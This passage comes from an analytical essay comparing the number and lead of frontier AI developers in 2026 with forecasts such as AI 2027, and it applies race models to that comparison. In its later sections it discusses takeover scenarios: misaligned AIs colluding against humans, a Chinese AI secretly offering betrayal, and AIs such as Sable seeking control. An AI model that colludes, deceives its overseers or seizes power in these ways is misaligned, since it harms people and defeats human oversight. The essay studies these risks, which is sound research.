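Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. *AI 2027* has DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, which is one of its most accurate assumptions about rivals.

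Much of the newer evidence compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these comparisons also give some indication of how capable Chinese models are. The indication is imperfect because some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November 2026.

| Test | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
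|---|---|---|
| ECI | earlier estimate, late 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tests, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |

The two AISI figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag grew slightly on general tests and shrank on AISI's cyber tasks, so the table shows no clear trend. No figure in the table is close to the couple of years that Aschenbrenner expected or the two-month lag that DeepCent reaches after its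 theft.

Public tests may make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60 per cent of it used private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though the models hadn't changed. A likely explanation is that developers train, on purpose or not, on material close to the public tests, and that this helps open-weight models more. The new version also included harder tasks, which may explain part of the increase.

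In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it set a new record among open-weight models, The Decoder reports. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes such comparisons because testers give every model the same simple setup for coding, whereas companies train their models to work inside particular coding tools. It's hard to say which side this disadvantages more. Interconnects puts the open-weight lag on the ECI at three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

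### Shares of the world's computing power

*AI 2027* comes closest to the actual split of computing power between countries. It assumes that China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026 and 10 per cent in August 2027, when American companies have 70 per cent. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 had gone to the United States by November 2026, and about 10 per cent to China. They count chips by where they end up, while the scenario's shares are based on ownership, so the close match may be partly luck.

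The match is worse for individual companies, and the estimates are much rougher. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world total in both 2026 and 2027. In Epoch AI's naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them, so an even split would give each about half of OpenBrain's share. At the illustration's growth rate, each would have around 13 per cent in late 2027 and wouldn't reach 20 per cent until 2029.

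Google could be larger than either, since it designs its own chips. Broadcom produces these chips, and the computing power it shipped in them doubled within one quarter of 2026. But Google also needs chips for search, advertising and cloud customers, so its total computing power doesn't show how much it uses for Gemini.

The scenario's Chinese collective has about 7.5 per cent of the world's compute. At least five companies share China's 10 per cent, so no real Chinese company is likely to have as much.

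Hardware is also a poor guide to which developers lead. Epoch AI's table includes estimates of the computation used to train some of the models. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used less than an eightieth as much as Grok 4 and scored slightly higher half a year later. Epoch labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the comparison. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, is one of the top five developers by computing power, yet the blogger thezvi writes in *AI #196* that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute", presumably to other developers.

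### Models that companies hold back

The ranks and lags above are based on models that companies released or let outsiders test. Leads among released models are about seven weeks, so a company that holds its models two months longer than its rival may be ahead internally even if it ranks second publicly.

Public scores may have overstated Anthropic's lag in spring 2026. On the scores published that May, Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI with Claude Opus 4.7. But in April it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were using it before any public release, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. These disclosures don't show how strong the model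 was at other tasks, but Anthropic probably wasn't three months behind in cyber skills.

OpenAI has held models back too. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September. Its public releases went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders never ranked the model in between. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The word "externally" leaves open whether an earlier in-house model had already reached it.

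Some models are available only to approved customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and only verified organisations can use it (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026)). OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It is easier to judge who leads when a model is restricted in this way than when it is unreleased, because the general version is public.

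The counterargument is that the companies release new models too often to hold them back for long. The reader who objected to the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that customers get the best coding models only about a month after the company does. Less than two and a half months passed between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so Anthropic may not have had 4.6 when it released 4.5. The reader called this speculation and wrote it before Mythos Preview. The guess may still be right for ordinary releases, but companies are most likely to hold back models with dangerous abilities, which matter most in scenarios of an intelligence explosion.

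### How many developers are at the front

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a company can be and still count. On the May 2026 scores, three companies are within about three months of the best released model, four are within four months and seven are within about eight months. DeepSeek would be an eighth company in the last group, since its V4-Pro did about as well as Z.ai's model in AISI's cyber tests. SpaceXAI might be a ninth.

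*AI 2027* starts with at least nine developers, which is about right, but it puts one company in front and five American followers in a loose group behind. In reality, three companies lead and keep overtaking each other. Aschenbrenner's "2-3 or so leading players" describes this better, though he expected the gaps between labs to widen as they stopped publishing.

No merger had taken place by early December 2026. According to thezvi, the American developers were planning some joint guardrails, but as separate companies. *AI 2027* has the Chinese companies sharing model weights and dividing up tasks by the end of 2026, but Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all still releasing their own models. Several of them publish their weights, so anyone, including the other developers, can already use their work.

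| | Assumed in *AI 2027* | Assumed in *Situational Awareness* | Observed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 or more, about 7 after the Chinese merger | 2 or 3 leading labs | 3 within about 3 months of the best model, 8 or 9 within about 8 months |
| Who leads | OpenBrain throughout | no company named | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all led since February 2024 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | growing, no figure | 0 to 2 months by one estimate, up to 4 by scores |
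| Lead over China | about 6 months in mid-2026 | years, if secrets stay secure | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Leader's share of compute | 20% | no figure for 2026 | perhaps 10% each for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| China's share of compute | 12% in mid-2026, 10% in August 2027 | no figure | about 10% |
| American merger | late 2027, in one ending | by 2027 or 2028 | none |
| Chinese merger | from mid-2026 | no merger described, but a huge state effort | none visible |

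## What happens to the conclusions when the number of developers changes

Some researchers have varied the number of developers in mathematical models of a race or in sets of contrasting scenarios. Their results help show how events in *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and the takeover stories would change if the number were different.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

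For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and beats a more capable team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7, which scores 0.2. The winner's AI then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whereas the loser's would have had a 30 per cent chance.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The teams' choices of safety level form a Nash equilibrium, meaning each team's choice is the best for it given what the others choose.

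The result depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** All teams choose s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose total safety and the chance is zero.
- **Each team knows only its own capability x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
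- **Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The best team chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

The first formula is the easiest to derive. Each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the rival's AI would have succeeded with probability s and the team values a rival's success e less than its own. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team has a 1/n chance of winning and disaster is then ε more likely. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en).

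### What happens as teams are added

Here are the chances of disaster for an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 1, the whole range of capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions, and when µ is 5, it is worth five times as much.

| Teams | Nobody knows, µ = 1 | Own capability known, µ = 1 | All known, µ = 1 | Own capability known, µ = 5 | All known, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 10% |
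| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 72% | 1.7% | 25% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in most columns. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. This exception is narrow. At µ = 5, disaster is more likely with six teams than with three, and with nine the chance is 10 per cent.

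When everyone knows everyone's capability, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the size of the leader's lead. With n teams, the leader's average lead over the second-best team is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a seventh with six. For a given lead, adding teams further back changes nothing, so a scenario with one clear leader and six distant followers should be about as safe as one with a single distant follower.

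The model also needs a realistic count of developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. With 72 teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the no-information formula gives a 97 per cent chance of disaster. But the formula assumes that all 72 have the same chance of winning, and most of them could never have trained a frontier model. The count matters a lot even among frontier developers. The same formula gives 33 per cent for the three developers within about three months of the best model in 2026, and 78 per cent for the nine within about eight months.

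Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging mergers is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Their model may make mergers look better than they are, because it omits the danger of one organisation becoming too powerful. It also omits the benefit of pooling compute, and it stops after the first AI, so a second developer's system can neither cause a disaster nor help to prevent one.

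### Newer race models

Some later models let teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team must complete a fixed number of steps to win, and unsafe steps are cheaper and faster. A team that skips precautions risks disaster only for itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same choice in a two-player race, where the risk rises with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

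A simplified version shows how the number of teams affects this choice. Suppose every other team is safe, the prize for winning is much larger than any other earnings, and teams that finish together share it. A safe team gets 1/n of the prize. An unsafe team finishes first and gets all of it unless there is a disaster, so its expected winnings are higher if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 with three and 83 with six. So more teams increase the temptation to develop unsafely here too, even when the unsafe team bears the whole risk.

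*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other recent models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and found that the firms can race forever only if that risk is low.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to slow down together, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that races are safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. The findings may differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other later, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose how fast to advance over time. It is reasonable to expect a firm to slow down more readily if it can see that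 its rival has. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of companies that release models every few months.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also presents its own model, which divides the pressure to race into discounting of the future, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. A sole developer would face no contest, but it might still discount the future and might still endanger the public.

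*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in such a race respond mainly to the risk, to their own attitude to risk or to their position. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, followers are more likely than the leader to develop unsafely, and a close field has more followers who still think they can win. But companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, so the experiment is only weak evidence about real developers.

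### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study from the research organisation RAND, vary how centralised AGI development is. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They drafted scenarios from existing literature, tested them in interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. Their eight scenarios combine two levels of centralisation with four outcomes:

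| Outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues say that what happens depends crucially on how centralised AGI development is. If it is centralised, either the United States or an adversary could gain a large advantage. If it is decentralised, countries might govern AGI together, or non-state groups might become powerful enough to destabilise the world.

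In the table, all four outcomes occur both with one developer and with several, but centralisation changes how each comes about. In RAND's summary of The Corked Bottle, for example, the world stops several developers after a large AI malfunction. The study can't show whether centralisation makes any outcome more or less likely, because Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their probability. They also warn that the scenarios may reflect the technical interests of the experts they interviewed.

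The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is. Separating the two helps when comparing scenarios, because a fast takeoff and a single developer often appear together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the ending.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the choice that Aschenbrenner's forecast raises. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the effect of centralising very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be net bad, because it would concentrate power. The analysis covers three effects:

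- **Racing.** A single project would have no Western competitors, though teams inside it could still compete. But regulation could also reduce racing among separate companies, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead over China and give the project more time to pause, unless China centralised too or bureaucracy slowed the Americans down.
- **Power.** A single project would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems and would work more closely with the government. This would increase the risk of a coup.
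- **Security.** One project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

The conclusion depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is. Forethought puts the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent and thinks a merger would make a pause possible could accept Forethought's analysis and still prefer a merger. Forethought acknowledges that the risks from takeover or dangerous weapons could outweigh those from concentrated power, but hasn't modelled this.

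An appendix argues that centralisation isn't inevitable. Expensive training reduces the number of projects, but if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two projects could share the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also be heavily involved through defence contracts without merging the projects.

Forethought also suggests ways to stop the leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One is to require the project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (hardware adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. At Aschenbrenner's rates, effective compute grows tenfold in about a year, so rivals could always buy a model about a year old. If research on algorithms ran 25 times faster, tenfold growth would take about a month. The rule, if enforced, would therefore keep rivals closer in time to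 the leader as progress accelerated.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments. Most of the series comes from a line of research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue.

### *AI 2027* with six equal American companies

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China has 10 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in August 2027 and OpenBrain has 20 per cent. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, which they attribute mainly to the difference in compute. If pace were proportional to compute and the American 70 per cent were instead split equally among six companies, each would have about 12 per cent and be only about 17 per cent faster than DeepCent.

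This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and DeepCent also has worse chips and algorithms. The American companies' advantage is smaller if we count only the compute that the projects can use. The six companies would share 50 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent each, while DeepCent has about 7.5 per cent. DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace with 7.5 per cent of the compute against OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and a curve fitted to those figures makes each American company about 8 per cent faster than DeepCent.

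The scenario's later numbers suggest that compute matters even less. After the merger in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times China's compute, but in February 2028 its research multiplier is only a third higher, at 200 versus 150. OpenBrain has only just regained the lead by then, so the difference might grow later.

A company that works 17 per cent faster than DeepCent gains about two months on it each year. At the original ratio of two to one, OpenBrain would gain twelve months a year. The companies would also reach each milestone later, since each has less compute than OpenBrain. At 58 per cent of OpenBrain's pace, the eight months between the theft of Agent-2 and the October vote would become almost 14 months, which would move the vote to spring 2028.

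In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had perhaps 10 per cent of the world's compute, so an equal split is closer to reality than giving OpenBrain 20 per cent. Even with equal compute, some of the six developers would probably still pull ahead because they had better researchers or algorithms.

### The race ending

In AI 2027's race ending, two developers' misaligned AIs agree to support each other against humans. Adding more developers therefore doesn't prevent this ending if their AIs are all misaligned and can collude. It might make the ending more likely, because the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4 is that a rival is close behind, and with six evenly matched American companies, OpenBrain would have five more close rivals.

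Having more AIs makes it less likely that all of them are misaligned. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all are misaligned is 81 per cent with two AIs and 48 per cent with seven, though similar training methods would raise the figure for seven.

The slowdown ending shows what might happen if one AI is aligned and another isn't. In July 2028, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4, the aligned American AI, negotiates with it and tells the White House. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it and its American partners are more powerful. People survive, so one aligned AI is enough if it is strong. An aligned AI at the sixth-best company would have much less to bargain with.

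Colluding would also be harder with more AIs. In the slowdown ending, the two AIs enforce their deal by designing a new AI and hardware that runs only that AI. The deal becomes hard to break once most chips in both countries run the new AI. OpenBrain has only two-sevenths of American compute in August 2027, so without a merger, the other companies' AIs would have to join the deal, or their developers would have to buy the new chips for some other reason.

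If AI 2027 had only one developer, its managers would lose their main reason to keep using Agent-4, making the race ending less likely. If they kept using it anyway, Agent-4 would still be misaligned and would have no rival AI to bargain with. The number of developers therefore affects the managers' decision more than it affects what a misaligned AI does afterwards.

### The slowdown ending

The slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months. The company stops using Agent-4 in October 2027, and by January 2028 its aligned successor, Safer-2, is about as capable as the October version of Agent-4.

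In the original story, the American followers are far enough behind that OpenBrain would still lead them after the slowdown, but DeepCent catches up. Without the extra compute from the merger, OpenBrain would regain the lead more slowly, if at all.

American cyberattacks would help in that case, because they slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent at first and 40 per cent by February 2028. Chinese attacks also slow OpenBrain, but only a little. In the original story, OpenBrain might therefore narrowly manage without the merger if DeepCent didn't get too far ahead first.

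With six equal American companies, the slowdown fails without a merger. Any company that paused for three months would fall behind the other five, and their newest systems might be as misaligned as Agent-4. A government order could pause all six, but that would leave DeepCent ahead. An American company moving 17 per cent faster than DeepCent would need about a year and a half to gain three months on it, or about five and a half months if cyberattacks slowed DeepCent by 25 per cent. The merger stops the other companies and provides the compute to overtake DeepCent.

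Combining the projects would also be harder to arrange if the companies were equally advanced. When one company is clearly ahead, the government knows whose project to expand, and the others may accept a place in it because they are behind. Six equal companies would have to agree on whose model, managers and safety methods to keep, while a Chinese competitor caught up. The estimate that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart in early 2026 suggests that a real slowdown would face this problem.

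### *Situational Awareness* with China level

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on trends in computing power and algorithms, so it would still hold if Chinese developers were level with American ones. So would his argument that AI systems would then speed up AI research. Closer competition with China might even bring AGI forward by increasing investment.

His safety plan would not work in its present form. Without a lead, the allies couldn't spend an extra six months on alignment without falling behind China, and the United States couldn't offer China a deal from a position of strength.

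A merger of the American labs might create a lead, but how long this would take depends heavily on how much the extra compute speeds up their work. If the merged project had five times as much compute as its Chinese rival and worked five times as fast, it would gain a two-year lead in six months. If it were only a third faster, as OpenBrain is in February 2028, gaining the same lead would take six years. China could also merge its developers in response.

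The case for guarding secrets would change too. China would gain little by stealing American algorithms if its own were as good, so better security would no longer give the United States a lead. Security would still help keep the technology from smaller states and terrorists.

Whether officials would start a government project is harder to predict. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. Those participants would probably find a government project more attractive if China were level with the US. But others would judge that there was more time, so being level with China wouldn't be enough by itself to produce Aschenbrenner's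 project.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this situation as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both economies grow most if the countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Two developers can therefore be enough for a dangerous race. Later versions add destabilising weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first. The result fits Aschenbrenner's pessimism about a treaty between equals, but the players are governments, so a merger of companies wouldn't reduce their number.

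### The takeover stories with a close rival

A close rival wouldn't change why Alex or Sable wants control, but it could change whether the AI succeeds and whether it ends up alone.

Two different chances matter here. Suppose each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of building an AI that would try to take over:

| Companies | At least one such AI | All the AIs are like this |
|---|---|---|
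| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.07% |

More companies make things worse if a single misaligned AI can defeat all the others, and much better if one trustworthy AI of similar strength can protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares' story of Sable, which gets far ahead of every other AI, fits the first case. Cotra's suggestion that near-equal models might help to supervise Alex depends on the second. Correlated training methods would bring both columns closer to 30 per cent.

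As Forethought's point about outside experts suggests, a rival company's engineers could also help by recognising signs of a takeover that Galvanic's managers had missed or preferred to ignore. But they would need access to Sable or to evidence about it, and Galvanic keeps Sable in-house at first.

A close rival would probably make each company less careful, too. In the race model with known capabilities, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. Halving Magma's lead would halve its safety level, unless the lead was long enough for Magma to be completely safe. The race experiment suggests that the follower would also be less careful. So a rival would give people a second chance to notice Alex's takeover, but it would also make a takeover attempt more likely. The models can't show which effect is larger, because in them any disaster is final.

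Since early 2024, the median model has held first place for about seven weeks. If a rival crossed Yudkowsky and Soares' boundary seven weeks after Sable, the fast version of their story could still end with one AI. The slow version would need a bargain between AIs or a successful attack on every rival.

### Which conclusions depend on the number

| Conclusion | Does it depend on the number? | Why |
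|---|---|---|
| Competition makes developers less safe | Usually | More developers usually mean smaller leads, though some models have exceptions |
| *AI 2027*: OpenBrain automates its research by 2027 | Only if the number changes its compute | Followers aren't part of the timeline calculation, but an equal split leaves each company with less compute |
| *AI 2027*: the American leader is much faster than DeepCent | Yes | With six equal companies, each is about 8 to 17 per cent faster, by a rough extrapolation |
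| *AI 2027*, race ending: misaligned AIs take over | No, if all the AIs are misaligned and can collude | Two AIs already strike a bargain; one strong aligned AI could change it |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: OpenBrain pauses and still leads | Yes | The pause costs three months, and the merger restores the lead |
| *Situational Awareness*: AGI by about 2027 | No | Trends in compute and algorithms give the date |
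| *Situational Awareness*: the allies can spend part of their lead on safety | Yes | If China is level, there is no lead to spend |
| *Situational Awareness*: the US government starts a project | Partly | A close rival alarms officials, but they could respond in other ways |
| Alex and Sable want control | No | Their goals come from training |
| Alex or Sable ends up as the only powerful AI | Yes | Each must gain power before a rival has a similar system |
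| Companies and governments gradually hand control to AI | Not on the number of developers | Competing users could all rent AI from one developer |
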